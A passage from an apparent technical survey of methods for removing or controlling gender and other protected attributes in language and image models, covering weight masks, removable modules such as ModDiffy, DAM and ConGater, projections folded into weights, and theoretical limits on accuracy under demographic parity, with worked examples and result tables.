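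In *Neuron-Level Interventions for Gendered and Gender-Neutral Generation in Language Models*, You, Nikeghbal and Diesner (2026) tried to control gender in generated text rather than remove it. They looked for neurons that respond mainly to feminine, masculine or gender-neutral sentences. When they asked a model to rewrite a sentence in one of these forms, they masked the activations of the neurons for the other two. Two annotators judged that the rewritten sentence had the intended form in 99.0% and 94.4% of cases, up from 85.4% and 86.9% without masking. One annotator found that the rewrites kept the original meaning slightly more often with masking, while the other found that they kept it in 85.9% of cases, down from 93.4%.

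Proskurina, Metzler and colleagues (2026), in *Debias-SparseGPT*, address bias that arises when developers compress a model by setting weights to zero. They extended SparseGPT, a compression method that also adjusts the remaining weights, by using pairs of texts X₀ and X₁ such as "Women don't know how to drive" and the same sentence about men. For each layer, the method looks for a compressed weight matrix Ŵ that minimises

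½ Σ ‖WX_i − ŴX_i‖² + ‖W(X₀ − X₁) − Ŵ(X₀ − X₁)‖²

The first term keeps the layer's outputs close to the original ones. The second keeps the difference between the two outputs close to the original difference. The terms are therefore meant to stop compression from changing how the model treats the two groups, but they don't remove a bias the model already had.

Proskurina and colleagues tested the compressed models with questions whose correct answer is "not stated", such as who is likely to fail a driving test when the text gives no clue. The questions cover gender and several other kinds of stereotype. With a quarter of its weights removed, Llama-3.1-8B answered 60.5% of them correctly, compared with 35.6% after ordinary SparseGPT and 30.1% before compression. The formula does not explain why the compressed model did better than the original. Proskurina and colleagues suggest that Llama changed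 so much because it had been uncertain about its answers.

The method did worse than SparseGPT on Qwen-2.5-7B when removing two weights from every group of four, with 24.9% correct answers against 28.5%. Adding 256 ordinary dialogues to the texts used for compression raised the scores to 47.3% for the method and 42.5% for SparseGPT, but both remained far below the original model's 73.2%.

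## Storing the removal in a small set of weight changes: ModDiffy (2022)

*Modular and On-demand Bias Mitigation with Attribute-Removal Subnetworks* (Hauzenberger, Masoudian and colleagues, 2022) introduces ModDiffy, which keeps one encoder and stores the gender removal separately, as a small set of changes to the encoder's weights. Users can add the changes to hide gender or leave them out to use the original classifier. Adversarial training normally produces a new encoder, so anyone who still wants the old one has to keep a second copy.

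A classifier should ignore gender when a text is about a nurse or a chief executive, but in their example, it may need gender to handle a text about pregnancy correctly. Users may want the original model for such texts, or when removal reduces accuracy. *Fair Classification with Efficient and Post-hoc Controllable Fairness-Accuracy Trade-off* (2026) adds that a company may have to change its balance between accuracy and fairness after deploying a model, and that retraining a very large model to do so is impractical.

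### The module and its three losses

If θ stands for the encoder's weights, the version without gender uses

θ + δ, where δ = m ∘ w

Here w contains a possible change for every weight, and the mask m, whose entries are mostly zero, selects which changes to apply. The masks in the previous section could only keep a weight of −0.3 or set it to 0, whereas δ can move it to any value, such as −0.2 or 0.5. The idea comes from diff pruning, which Guo, Rush and Kim introduced in 2021 to store what a model learns for a new task.

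The module δ is trained to minimise the sum of three losses:

- The task loss measures how well the classifier predicts occupations when δ is switched on. The same final layer serves both versions of the encoder, so the altered representations must stay close enough to the original format for that layer to work.
- The debiasing loss is the adversarial loss with gradient reversal, averaged over five adversaries. Hauzenberger and colleagues also tried maximum mean discrepancy, the measure that LEOPARD minimises.
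- The sparsity loss keeps the number of changed weights small.

A plain count of changed weights has no useful gradient. During training, the program therefore draws each entry of m at random from a distribution that often gives exactly zero. A trainable score a_j controls how often this happens. With the settings in these experiments, the sparsity loss is proportional to the expected number of non-zero entries:

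L_sparsity ∝ Σ σ(a_j), where σ(a) = 1 / (1 + e^(−a))

A score of 5 gives a weight a 99% chance of being changed, and a score of −3 gives it a 5% chance. Afterwards the program keeps only the largest changes, to at most 1% of BERT's weights, and trains those further with the first two losses. The finished module is small, but training it takes considerable computing resources because w starts with an entry for every weight.

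The module can be trained in two ways. In post-hoc training, the researchers first fine-tune BERT on the main task, then freeze it and its final layer and train only the module. This also works for a classifier that is already in use. In parallel training, they use each batch of texts first to update the encoder and the final layer on the main task, and then to update the module and the final layer while the encoder is frozen. Training the final layer in both steps lets it adapt to representations with and without gender information.

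### Results on biographies and dialect

Hauzenberger and colleagues tested ModDiffy on Bias in Bios, with names and pronouns removed, and on about 62,000 tweets labelled as hateful, abusive, spam or none of these. The tweets' dialect labels came from Blodgett's model. One baseline is an adapter, a small trainable network inserted into the layers of a frozen model. Leakage is a probe's accuracy averaged over the two groups, so chance is 50%. All figures are averages over five runs with BERT-Base.

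| Method | Occupation accuracy | Gender leakage | Tweet accuracy | Dialect leakage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuned | 84.1% | 67.2% | 82.0% | 93.0% |
| Fine-tuned with adversaries | 84.2% | 56.9% | 81.9% | 84.5% |
| Adapter with adversaries | 84.6% | 60.8% | 80.5% | 65.6% |
| ModDiffy, post-hoc | 84.5% | 61.6% | 81.3% | 66.0% |
| ModDiffy, parallel | 84.2% | 53.7% | 81.2% | 75.4% |

On biographies, the parallel version leaked 3.2 points less than adversarial fine-tuning at the same accuracy. The post-hoc version removed less than half as much gender information. Replacing the adversaries with maximum mean discrepancy raised leakage to 58.8% for the parallel version and 64.5% for the post-hoc version. INLP reduced leakage to 50.5%, but it also reduced occupation accuracy to 66.2%.

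The 53.7% looks too low, because Jourdan and colleagues estimate that gender can be guessed correctly 62% of the time from occupation alone. ModDiffy's classifier still gets 84.2% of occupations right, so a probe on its representations should do almost as well. The training data probably explains the gap. Hauzenberger and colleagues repeated biographies until each occupation had as many women as men, and a probe trained on such data cannot learn that occupation is a clue to gender. The test data kept the natural mix of women and men. The leakage figures therefore probably measure only the gender information beyond occupation, and they should not be compared directly with those for Obliviator or LEOPARD. The probes also had the same two-layer design as the adversaries, so another kind of probe might find more gender information.

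On dialect, the parallel version did about ten points worse than both the adapter and post-hoc training. Its results varied considerably between runs, which Hauzenberger and colleagues attribute to the small dataset. But the three methods ranked in the same order with BERT-Mini, a much smaller model, so chance probably doesn't fully explain the gap.

### How many weights change

The parallel module for biographies changed 0.27% of BERT's weights, or about 300,000. Changing 0.01%, or about 11,000 weights, was enough for gender on PAN16. The module for age on PAN16 changed the full 1% allowed, and the one for dialect changed 0.18%. Changes for age and dialect were concentrated in the last few layers, while those for gender in biographies were spread more evenly and densest in the third layer.

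When Hauzenberger and colleagues repeated the training from different random starting points, the modules changed mostly different weights. Many small sets of changes can apparently remove gender information, so we can't conclude that the weights a module changes are where BERT stores gender.

### Adding a gender module to an age module

Since every module is a set of changes to the same weights, a user can add two of them:

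θ + δ_gender + δ_age

Using the two modules together may not work, because each was trained without the other. PAN16 has labels for both gender and age, so it can be used to test this. The table shows results for the post-hoc version. There are five age groups, so chance accuracy for age is 20%.

| Module | Mention accuracy | Gender leakage | Age leakage |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 93.5% | 70.4% | 53.6% |
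| Gender | 93.7% | 57.0% | 45.4% |
| Age | 93.7% | 63.7% | 31.7% |
| Gender + age, trained separately | 92.3% | 57.7% | 32.0% |
| One module trained on both | 93.6% | 52.6% | 30.9% |

Used together, the two modules hid each attribute about as well as the module made for it, and accuracy fell by 1.4 points. A single module trained on both attributes did better, but it cannot be split into one module per attribute. Combining the modules in the parallel version did not lower accuracy, but this is a weaker test because the gender module alone had already lowered age leakage to 32.2%.

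The modules interfered with each other in BERT-Mini. Adding the age module to the gender module raised gender leakage from 55.9% to 60.7% with parallel training, and from 55.7% to 59.3% with post-hoc training. So the conclusion that separately trained modules can be merged holds only for the larger model, on one dataset and with two attributes.

### Adapters joined by a fusion layer

The same research group in Linz developed two other kinds of removable module. In *Parameter-efficient Modularised Bias Mitigation via AdapterFusion*, Kumar, Lesota and colleagues (2023) use web searches to illustrate the need for such modules, although they tested theirs only on classifiers. They argue that a search for "how to become CEO?" should not depend on gender, but that one for "earliest pregnancy symptoms" may need gender information.

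Their method, DAM, leaves BERT frozen and trains one adapter for the main task. It then trains a separate adapter for each protected attribute, using only the adversarial loss. Finally, it freezes all the adapters and trains a fusion layer that mixes their outputs:

output = a_task v_task + a_gender v_gender

The v's are the adapters' outputs. For each input, the fusion layer computes the weights a, which add up to 1. To switch the removal off, the user uses only v_task. Unlike ModDiffy's modules, which are simply added, the adapters need a fusion layer trained for the combination in use.

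On biographies, DAM reached 84.9% accuracy with 58.9% leakage, compared with 84.4% and 60.9% for a single adapter trained on both goals. Fully retraining BERT against adversaries gave similar results (84.2% and 58.4%), so DAM's main advantage is that it can be switched off. On PAN16, removing gender and age together left gender leakage at 51.6% and age leakage at 22.0%, both close to chance, with 92.4% task accuracy. But DAM trains 24.8 million values for BERT-Base, including the task adapter, whereas a ModDiffy module changes at most about 1.1 million.

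### Gates with adjustable strength

ModDiffy and DAM offer removal or no removal. Masoudian, Volaucnik and colleagues (2024), in *Effective Controllable Bias Mitigation for Classification and Retrieval using Gate Adapters*, added a dial. Their module, ConGater, multiplies each number in a layer's output h by a gate between 0 and 1:

output = h ∘ g, where g = 1 − log₂(ω + 1) / (1 + e^v)

A small network computes v from h, so the gates differ from text to text. The user sets ω. At ω = 0, every gate is 1 and the module does nothing. At ω = 1, the formula becomes the ordinary sigmoid function. If v is −2, for instance, the gate is 1 at ω = 0, about 0.48 at ω = 0.5 and 0.12 at ω = 1. Training uses only ω = 0 and ω = 1, and the formula gives the gates for values in between.

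At full strength on biographies, BERT-Base with ConGater reached 85.0% accuracy and 58.7% leakage, compared with 84.0% and 60.8% for adversarial fine-tuning. On the tweets labelled for dialect, leakage was 67.5%, compared with 84.4%. New probes trained at each setting recovered steadily less of the protected attribute as ω rose. Masoudian and colleagues show how changing ω shifts the predicted probabilities for a female physician whom the original classifier had labelled a nurse. Across the datasets, lower leakage did not reliably reduce the true-positive-rate gap, which narrowed only slightly for biographies.

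The dial was more clearly useful in a search experiment with 215 queries for which gender bias would matter. The module was trained to make the top results more gender-neutral. The ranking score is higher when a relevant result appears nearer the top.

| Model | Ranking score | Neutrality |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuned, no penalty | 0.234 | 0.904 |
| Fine-tuned, strongest penalty | 0.079 | 0.972 |
| ConGater, ω = 0.4 | 0.227 | 0.917 |
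| ConGater, ω = 0.8 | 0.208 | 0.942 |
| ConGater, ω = 1 | 0.168 | 0.970 |

One trained ConGater covered every level of neutrality, while ordinary fine-tuning needed a new model for each. At the highest level, ConGater's ranking score was about twice as good as the fine-tuned model's.

The removal can be switched off as well as on. Masoudian and colleagues warn that their model can still make biased decisions, which they say would be dangerous in uses such as job recommendation.

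### Successors from 2025 and 2026

ModDiffy is part of *FairLangProc* (2025), a Python package of fairness methods for language models. ModDiffy's modules resemble task vectors, which *On Fairness of Task Arithmetic* (2025) describes as the difference between a model's weights before and after fine-tuning. Users can add or subtract task vectors without further training, but unlike ModDiffy's modules, task vectors are not restricted to a small share of the weights.

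Later papers also make the strength of the removal adjustable. *You Only Debias Once* (2025) reports that a single model covered a range of trade-offs between accuracy and demographic parity for gender on toxic comments, while each competing method needed 20 models. *Lightweight Fairness for LLM-Based Recommendations via Kernelized Projection and Gated Adapters* (2026) uses one projection per protected attribute in a recommendation system built on a language model, and adjusts the projection's strength for each user. It then adds small weight changes to restore useful information that the projections removed.

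In Zhou, Liu and Jiang (2025), in *FairNet*, the switch is automatic. A detector estimates from the hidden layers whether a text belongs to a disadvantaged group, and the weights change only if its score p exceeds a threshold τ:

W + 1[p > τ] BA

B and A are two thin matrices whose product has the same shape as W, but storing the two takes far fewer numbers than storing W. They are trained to bring representations of the two groups closer together within each class. Leaving the correction on for every input lowered accuracy on a sentence-comparison task from 82.6% to 81.0%, though it slightly helped the worst-off group.

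Zhou and colleagues also combined a module for race with one for gender in a BERT hate-speech classifier. A combined measure of the differences in true- and false-positive rates fell from 20.1 to 9.8 points for race and from 12.9 to 8.2 for gender, with almost no change in accuracy. With the smaller DistilBERT, adding the gender module narrowed the differences in errors but widened the difference in how often each gender received a given prediction, from 7.6 to 12.9 points. FairNet is also unsuitable for hiding gender, because its detector depends on finding gender in the representation.

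Tang, Hosseini and colleagues (2026), in *FairNVT*, again use separate adapters for the task and the protected attribute, but add random noise to the protected-attribute adapter's output before passing both outputs to the classifier. A further loss penalises departures from demographic parity. They compared their method with the two from Linz, DAM and ConGater, on biographies. The parity difference was 2.0 points for BERT without removal, 2.2 for DAM, 1.9 for ConGater and 1.6 for FairNVT. ConGater was the most accurate, at 82.4%, against 80.6% for FairNVT and 80.3% for DAM.

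Their tests on photographs show that noise can make a probe underestimate how much gender information remains. In one version without the parity loss, the probe predicted gender with only 52.9% accuracy, yet the classifier predicted a smile 14.5 percentage points more often for one gender than for the other. With equally large groups, guessing gender from those predictions alone would be correct about 57% of the time (50% plus half of 14.5 points), so the probe had missed some of the gender information in the representation.

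## How masking weights differs from adversarial removal

"Weight mask" describes where a method makes its change, while "adversarial" describes how the information to remove is chosen. Comparing masks with adversaries therefore involves two separate choices, and ModDiffy combines the two approaches by training weight changes against adversaries.

### Where the change happens and what guides it

A method can change the model's weights or the representation they produce. Adversarial training changes the weights by retraining the encoder, and the representation changes as a result. A projection edits the encoder's output without changing the encoder.

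Adversarial training and INLP both use a gender classifier to determine what to remove. Other methods use a statistical measure such as covariance, comparisons between paired examples, or human judgments.

Other studies test further combinations. *Projective Methods for Mitigating Gender Bias in Pre-trained Language Models* (2024) takes gender directions from pairs of sentences that differ only in gender, and projects them out at several points inside BERT. In *Debiasing Algorithm through Model Adaptation*, Limisiewicz, Mareček and Musil (2023) built a projection into the weights of the language model LLaMA, a method called DAMA. In their study of hospital summaries, Liu and colleagues froze Llama and used gradient reversal to train a small set of added weight changes, which they call SurfaceLoRA.

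Two other methods work on image classifiers. BISE, from *Bias In, Bias Out?* (De Moura Matos, Sad Saoud and colleagues, 2026), learns which neurons of a frozen classifier to switch off. *CutClean* (Magliolo, Pastore and colleagues, 2026) removes whole channels, groups of weights that each produce one feature map. Both methods train an auxiliary classifier to predict the unwanted attribute, then minimise the mutual information between its predictions and the attribute's true labels. Mutual information is as high when this classifier is always wrong as when it is always right, so these methods don't reward making it reliably wrong, whereas plain gradient reversal can.

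| What guides the removal | Change to the representation | Change to the weights |
|---|---|---|
| A classifier that predicts the attribute | INLP, RLACE, gradient-based projection, TaCo, DAM, ConGater | Adversarial training, ModDiffy with adversaries, SurfaceLoRA, BISE, CutClean |
| A statistical measure | SAL, LEACE, SPLINCE, Obliviator, LEOPARD | ModDiffy with maximum mean discrepancy, DAMA |
| Paired examples | Bolukbasi's word pairs, projections inside BERT, masked activations | Masked BERT, Debias-SparseGPT |
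| Human judgement | SHIFT | FIND |

Adversarial Scrubber fits both columns, because it retrains BERT and adds a network after it.

Masked BERT and its adversarial baseline differed in both respects, so the comparison between them can't tell us which difference mattered.

Hauzenberger and colleagues provide a cleaner test, because they trained five kinds of change with both adversaries and maximum mean discrepancy. The table shows how accurately a probe predicted dialect from their tweet classifiers, with the standard deviation over five runs. After ordinary fine-tuning, the probe was 93.0% accurate.

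| What the training changes | Adversaries | Maximum mean discrepancy |
|---|---|---|
| All weights | 84.5% ± 3.9 | 87.3% ± 0.5 |
| An adapter | 65.6% ± 0.1 | 82.1% ± 1.3 |
| One sparse set of changes for task and removal | 66.8% ± 3.7 | 91.8% ± 0.2 |
| ModDiffy, post-hoc | 66.0% ± 1.2 | 91.1% ± 0.9 |
| ModDiffy, parallel | 75.4% ± 3.7 | 85.5% ± 0.4 |

The removal method and the choice of which weights to train both affected the results. Adversaries removed more than maximum mean discrepancy in every row, by 3 to 25 points. Retraining all the weights was the worst option with adversaries but the third best with maximum mean discrepancy. On biographies, adversaries also removed more in all five cases, by 0.8 to 5.1 points. The probes had the same design as the adversaries, which may have favoured adversarial training.

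### Masking a column of the last layer

Suppose a classifier's last layer receives two features. The first is 3 for women and 0 for men. The second has nothing to do with gender and is 1 for both people in this example. The weights are

W = [[2, 1], [−1, 1]]

with one row per class and one column per feature. The woman's representation is f = (3, 1), so her outputs are

Wf = (2 × 3 + 1 × 1, −1 × 3 + 1 × 1) = (7, −2)

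and the classifier is almost certain that she belongs to the first class. The man's representation is (0, 1) and his outputs are (1, 1), a tie. The whole difference comes from the gender feature.

A mask that sets the first column to zero gives the woman

[[0, 1], [0, 1]] (3, 1) = (1, 1)

which matches the man's outputs. The prediction no longer uses gender. But the encoder still produces (3, 1) for her and (0, 1) for him, so a probe on f can tell them apart from the first number alone. The new tie also shows why FIND retrains the last layer after masking: the remaining weights may not separate the classes.

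Deleting the feature before the last layer has the same effect on the prediction. Setting the first number to 0 makes the woman's representation (0, 1), and the original W again gives (1, 1). A probe given only the edited representation can no longer distinguish her from the man.

### Folding a projection into the weights

Deleting a feature is a simple projection. To project out a direction u of length 1, one multiplies the representation by

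P = I − u uᵀ

where I is the identity matrix, which leaves a vector unchanged. For several perpendicular directions, one subtracts a term like u uᵀ for each. *Exploring the Linear Subspace Hypothesis in Gender Bias Mitigation* (2020) uses this form to restate Bolukbasi's method for word embeddings.

A linear last layer computes W(Px), and the order of the two multiplications makes no difference:

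W(Px) = (WP)x

One can therefore leave the representation alone and replace W with WP. If u = (0.6, 0.8), then

P = [[0.64, −0.48], [−0.48, 0.36]]

WP = [[0.8, −0.6], [−1.12, 0.84]]

For f = (3, 1), projecting first gives Pf = (1.44, −1.08), and W turns this into (1.8, −2.52). Multiplying f by WP gives the same result. LEACE also adds a constant to the representation, which the last layer's constants can absorb.

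Ravfogel and colleagues used this equivalence to examine INLP on word counts, where each column of W corresponds to one word. INLP changed the weights of gender-biased words 1.23 times as much as those of the average word.

Masking a column is equivalent to a special case of projection. A mask can only keep a weight or set it to 0, whereas most projections also change weights to other values, such as from 1 to −0.6. This matters when gender is spread over many features. If two features are both 3 for women and 0 for men, masking one leaves the gender difference in the other, while projecting out the direction from (0, 0) to (3, 3) removes it from both.

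Gender information can be spread widely across an image embedding. *Bias Is a Subspace, Not a Coordinate* (2025) tested a method that replaces the 100 most gender-related of the 512 numbers in embeddings of face photographs. A linear probe predicted gender with 94.7% accuracy before the replacement and still with over 90% afterward.

### Masks inside the encoder

The equivalence holds because nothing nonlinear comes between the projection and W. A mask inside an encoder, by contrast, is followed by nonlinear layers.

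Suppose an encoder has a single neuron that computes

h = max(0, a − 2g)

where a is the evidence that someone is a surgeon, and g is 1 for women and 0 for men. Two women with a = 1 and a = 2 both get h = 0. If a mask switches off the weight −2, they get 1 and 2. No edit to the original h could have the same effect, because h is 0 for both women and any function of it treats them alike. The mask has recovered a distinction that the original encoder had thrown away.

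A real encoder has many neurons, and some may preserve the distinction, but no general formula turns an inner mask into a projection of the final representation. Researchers have to run the masked model and train a new probe to find out what the mask removed.

One can fold a projection into an inner layer, as DAMA does. If u is now the list of numbers entering the last matrix W of a feed-forward block (the part of a layer that processes each token separately), then

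P(Wu) = (PW)u

so replacing W with PW projects that block's output. Later representations do change in this case. But the model adds each block's output to a running total, so the projection removes only what the edited block would have contributed. Gender information from earlier layers can still get through.

Limisiewicz and colleagues edited nine of the 32 layers in the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA, removing 256 directions from each. They measured the probability of "he" minus that of "she" after prompts about various occupations. Before the edit, this difference rose by 0.235 for each one-point rise in an occupation's stereotype score; afterward, it fell by 0.005. The effect of factual gender, which the model should keep for words such as "waitress", also fell, from 0.320 to 0.038.

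### Labels, retraining and undoing the change

The practical differences depend on the particular method more than on whether it uses a mask.

| Method | Gender labels | What it trains or computes | How to undo it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training | Needed | The whole model | Return to a saved copy |
| INLP, LEACE | Needed | A projection, usually followed by a new last layer | Drop the projection and restore the old last layer |
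| FIND | Not needed | A new last layer | Restore the old last layer |
| Masked BERT | Needed, unless triplets are available | The masks and a classifier | Remove the masks |
| ModDiffy | Needed | The module, and in parallel training the model too | Leave out the module |

According to Lertvittayakumjorn and colleagues, FIND needs only the trained model and its training data. But to measure whether bias had fallen, they also needed to know which biographies contained male or female words.

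Triplets can also replace labels when training a mask. To separate meaning from syntax, Zhang and colleagues translated sentences into Czech and back, which kept the meaning but changed the wording. They also replaced the content words of the original sentences, which kept the syntax but changed the meaning. For gender, one could swap words such as "he" and "she", but a mask trained on such pairs might miss the subtler clues that remain after gendered words are deleted.

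Removing the masks from masked BERT restores the original pretrained BERT, which has not been trained on the main task, whereas leaving out a ModDiffy module restores a working classifier.

Merging a change into the weights makes it harder to undo. The matrix [[0, 1], [0, 1]] no longer contains the original 2 and −1, so restoring the feature requires a copy of W. DAMA has the same drawback, but its edited model is no larger than the original. Proskurina and colleagues also adjust the weights that their mask keeps, so restoring only the deleted weights would not recover the original model.

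### What someone with access can recover

Someone who sees only the predictions cannot tell whether a developer projected the representation or folded the projection into W. The difference matters when a company stores representations for search or shares them with another team. If it stores x and uses WP only for predictions, a probe can predict gender from x as easily as before. Storing Px instead prevents a linear probe from predicting gender, though a nonlinear one may still succeed.

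Training the encoder protects the stored representation only if the training targeted that representation. Liu and colleagues found that, for both gender and race, targeting the last token reduced leakage there, but the average over all tokens remained highly predictive of the attribute.

The output can also reveal race. A classifier given only the generated hospital summaries predicted it with 29.9% accuracy, where chance was 20%. Accuracy was 29.8% on summaries written by people, so the summarization model may just have reproduced clues that normally appear in such texts.

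A removable mask or module does not protect gender information from someone who has the original weights and can run the model without the mask or module. A company that wants to hide gender from its users must therefore control whether it is applied. Deleting the original model after adversarial training prevents this workaround, but the new representation may still leak gender information.

### How stable the training is

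Adversarial training can be slow to learn the main task. When Elazar and Goldberg used five adversaries, task accuracy stayed at chance for the first five passes through the data. They tried restarting the adversary at intervals, giving it a head start, and randomly switching off parts of the representation during training. None of these changes worked better than their other methods.

Hauzenberger and colleagues' results suggest that instability comes more from the adversary than from where the model is changed. In every row of their dialect results except the adapter's (four of five), leakage varied more between runs with adversaries than with maximum mean discrepancy. But on biographies, leakage varied by similar amounts under the two objectives, for both full fine-tuning and parallel ModDiffy.

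Like adversarial training, the pruning method of Magliolo and colleagues alternates between training classifiers to predict the private attribute and training the network to make them fail. They nevertheless present pruning as a way to avoid the instability of adversarial training. The pruning step removes the channels with the smallest weights, regardless of the attribute, then checks whether the last classifier's accuracy is below a chosen limit.

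Most of the removal seems to happen before pruning. When the main task was to recognise blonde hair in face photographs, the alternating training alone lowered the last classifier's accuracy on validation data from 90.6% to 51.1%. The final network, with 60% of its channels removed, scored 62.7% on test data, compared with 87.6% for an ordinary network. These scores come from a classifier that took part in the training, so a new probe might recover more. The method also needs careful tuning, since the best penalty strength was 1,000 for blonde hair and 5 for heavy make-up.

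LEACE and SAL avoid this kind of instability because they compute the projection directly from the data. Rerunning either on the same representations and labels gives the same projection.

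## What removal costs in accuracy and whether decisions become fairer

In the experiments above, removing gender information lowered accuracy by up to about 19 points, but sometimes left it unchanged or raised it. The table compares the main results. The task column gives the change in points relative to the same classifier without removal.

| Method | Data | Attribute | Task score | Leakage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
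| One adversary | PAN16 | Gender | −1.9 | 60.1% → 58.5% |
| Five adversaries | PAN16 | Gender | −3.2 | 60.1% → 54.1% |
| Adversarial Scrubber | PAN16 | Gender | 0.0 (F1) | 68.6 → 48.6 (F1) |
| Three diverse adversaries | Dialect tweets | Race | +2.9 | 85.6% → 84.5% |
| Adversary, fifth block | COCO photographs | Gender | −1.2 (F1) | 70.5% → 64.9% |
| INLP, frozen BERT | Biographies | Gender | −7.2 | 99.3% → 53.2% |
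| INLP, fine-tuned BERT | Biographies | Gender | −0.1 | 96.9% → 53.0% |
| RLACE, frozen BERT | Biographies | Gender | −0.3 | 99.3% → 52.5% |
| Gradient-based projection, frozen BERT | Biographies | Gender | −1.1 | 99.3% → 69.7% |
| Obliviator, supervised, frozen BERT | Biographies | Gender | about −19 | to about 56% |
| Autoencoder, frozen BERT | Biographies | Gender | about −6 | to about 56% |
| Obliviator, unsupervised | Dialect tweets, 50% split | Race | −0.9 | to 55% |
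| Obliviator, unsupervised | Dialect tweets, 80% split | Race | −14.6 | to 55% |
| FIND, crowd's choices | Surgeons and nurses | Gender | −1.6 (F1) | not measured |
| Masked BERT | Tweets, toxicity | Race | 0.0 | 93.0% → 59.8% |
| ModDiffy, parallel | Biographies | Gender | +0.1 | 67.2% → 53.7% |
| Masked attention weights | GLUE | Gender | −5.0 to −17.1 | not measured |

Only a few of these rows are directly comparable. The INLP and RLACE rows for frozen BERT use the same encoder, dataset and linear probe, and the Obliviator and autoencoder rows both use a nonlinear probe. RLACE appears to lose far less accuracy than Obliviator, but it also removes less gender information, since nonlinear classifiers still predicted gender with over 90% accuracy after RLACE.

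Other rows differ in the probe's input, which was the classifier's output for the photographs and a hidden representation for most of the texts. ModDiffy's probe probably did not capture the clues to gender that occupation gives. The diverse adversaries and masked BERT were trained on skewed data and tested on balanced data.

The last row uses GLUE, a general language benchmark, and no probe. Part of the drop in score comes from freezing BERT's weights. When Joniak and Aizawa let the weights change along with a fine-grained mask, the GLUE score rose by 6 to 12 points, and they report no significant change in bias.

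The same method can lower accuracy by very different amounts on the same dataset. On biographies, INLP lowered it by 5.7 points in its original study, 7.2 in the RLACE study and 17.9 in the ModDiffy study. The encoder is one reason for the variation. INLP barely lowered accuracy when BERT had been fine-tuned on occupations, perhaps because fine-tuning makes occupation easy to predict from many directions.

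Reported accuracy losses also differ because researchers choose different trade-offs between accuracy and fairness, and each figure reflects only one of them. In *Balancing out Bias*, Han and colleagues ran INLP until the true-positive-rate gap had fallen from 16.0 to 6.7 points, and accuracy fell from 82.3% to 70.5%. Shen, Li and colleagues (2022) chose the settings differently in *fairlib*, a software library with 14 fairness methods. Accuracy stayed at 82.3%, but the gap narrowed only from 14.9 to 11.4 points.

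### The limit set by base rates

Some of the cost is unavoidable if men and women differ in how often they belong to a class. Zhao and Gordon (2019), in *Inherent Tradeoffs in Learning Fair Representations*, proved a lower bound on the errors of any classifier that satisfies demographic parity:

Err_men + Err_women ≥ |p_men − p_women|

Here Err is a group's error rate, and p is its base rate, the share of its members who really belong to the class.

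Suppose that 80% of the men and 20% of the women in a dataset are surgeons. Parity requires the classifier to label the same share q of each group as surgeons. If it labels 50% of the men, it must be wrong about at least 30% of them, because the predicted and true shares can differ only through errors. In general,

Err_men ≥ |0.8 − q| and Err_women ≥ |q − 0.2|

The two right-hand sides add up to at least 0.6 for any q. With equally many men and women, the overall error rate is the average of the error rates for men and for women, so it is at least 30% and accuracy cannot exceed 70%.

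When the groups differ in size, overall accuracy can hide a loss of accuracy for the smaller group. Suppose the same dataset has 90 men and 10 women. A classifier that labels every man correctly and calls 80% of the women surgeons would satisfy parity with 94% overall accuracy, but it would mislabel 60% of the women.

Partial removal relaxes the limit. If the classifier's parity gap is 20 points instead of zero, the error rates need only add up to 0.4, and accuracy can reach 80%. Zhao and Gordon also prove a version that depends on how much the two groups' representations differ. For equally large groups, one can rewrite it in terms of leakage:

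accuracy ≤ a + (1 − |p_men − p_women|) / 2

where a is the accuracy of the best possible gender probe. In the example, accuracy can be at most 20 points higher than leakage. A representation with 50% leakage allows at most 70% accuracy, and perfect accuracy requires a representation with at least 80% leakage.

The INLP experiment on skewed tweets had the same base rates, with sentiment in place of occupation. INLP reduced accuracy from 84% to 67%. The high starting accuracy suggests that the test tweets had the same skew as the training tweets. If so, no classifier that satisfied parity could have exceeded 70% accuracy.

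For biographies, the limit explains much less of the lost accuracy. Someone who knows only a person's occupation can guess their gender correctly 62% of the time. Extending the limit to many occupations, and treating the groups as equally large, gives a maximum accuracy of roughly 88%. Classifiers on frozen BERT start at about 80%, so base rates alone do not make any loss necessary. The 19 points that Obliviator lost must come largely from the way BERT mixes gender with occupation, or from the method itself. The autoencoder lost less accuracy at the same leakage, which supports this.

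Zhao and Gordon tested adversarial training on census data, with the main task of predicting whether a person earned more than $50,000. In that data, 31.0% of men and 11.3% of women did.

| Weight of the adversary's loss | Overall error | Sum of the groups' error rates | Parity gap | Difference in error rates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No adversary | 15.7% | 27.5% | 18.9 points | 11.5 points |
| 1 | 16.2% | 28.6% | 11.3 points | 10.6 points |
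| 5 | 16.6% | 29.5% | 3.2 points | 10.6 points |
| 50 | 20.1% | 36.0% | 2.8 points | 11.2 points |

Removing gender information closed most of the parity gap and lowered accuracy by 0.9 points. Increasing the weight from 5 to 50 lowered accuracy by another 3.5 points and narrowed the gap by only 0.4. The ordinary classifier already made more errors than the bound requires, so it could satisfy parity with a smaller loss of accuracy than a perfect classifier could.

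### Why a balanced test gives another picture

When each class in the test set has as many men as women, the base rates are equal and the bound is zero. Removing gender information can then improve accuracy.

Suppose one classifier calls every man a surgeon and every woman a nurse. In the dataset where 80% of the men and 20% of the women are surgeons, it is right 80% of the time. A second classifier ignores gender and correctly identifies 75% of the surgeons and 75% of the nurses in both groups. Replacing the first classifier with the second lowers accuracy by 5 points on this dataset. On a balanced test set, the same replacement raises accuracy from 50% to 75%.

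This is probably why the diverse adversaries gained accuracy in the table and masked BERT lost none. Testing on skewed data estimates performance better if a company will use the classifier on people with the same skew, while testing on balanced data is better for checking whether the classifier relies on gender, or how it would perform if the skew disappeared.

### When removal guided by a probe damages the task

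Kumar and colleagues argue that a probe may lead a removal method to target the wrong features. In the simplified representation they used to analyse adversarial training, the gender features alone can predict gender perfectly. They prove that a probe will still also use the occupation features if these help to separate men from women among the texts closest to the probe's boundary, because this widens the margin.

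Suppose a representation is (t, g), where t is positive for surgeons and negative for nurses, and g is 1 for men and −1 for women. A fair classifier looks only at t. The probe learns the weights (0.6, 0.8), so INLP changes the first number to

0.64t − 0.48g

A man and a woman who are both surgeons with t = 0.5 now have values of −0.16 and 0.80. The unchanged classifier, which was fair before gender was removed, is now unfair because it labels the man a nurse and the woman a surgeon. Only one direction is left after this round, and a second round can delete that too.

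To test the argument, Kumar and colleagues trained classifiers on texts from a single group, so that they had no reason to use the attribute. INLP should have left these classifiers' accuracy unchanged. On PAN16, with gender as the attribute, accuracy eventually fell below 60% whenever gender and the main task were correlated. Accuracy fell to chance on a task that involved recognising contradictions between sentences, with negation words as the unwanted cue. It fell faster when the correlation was stronger.

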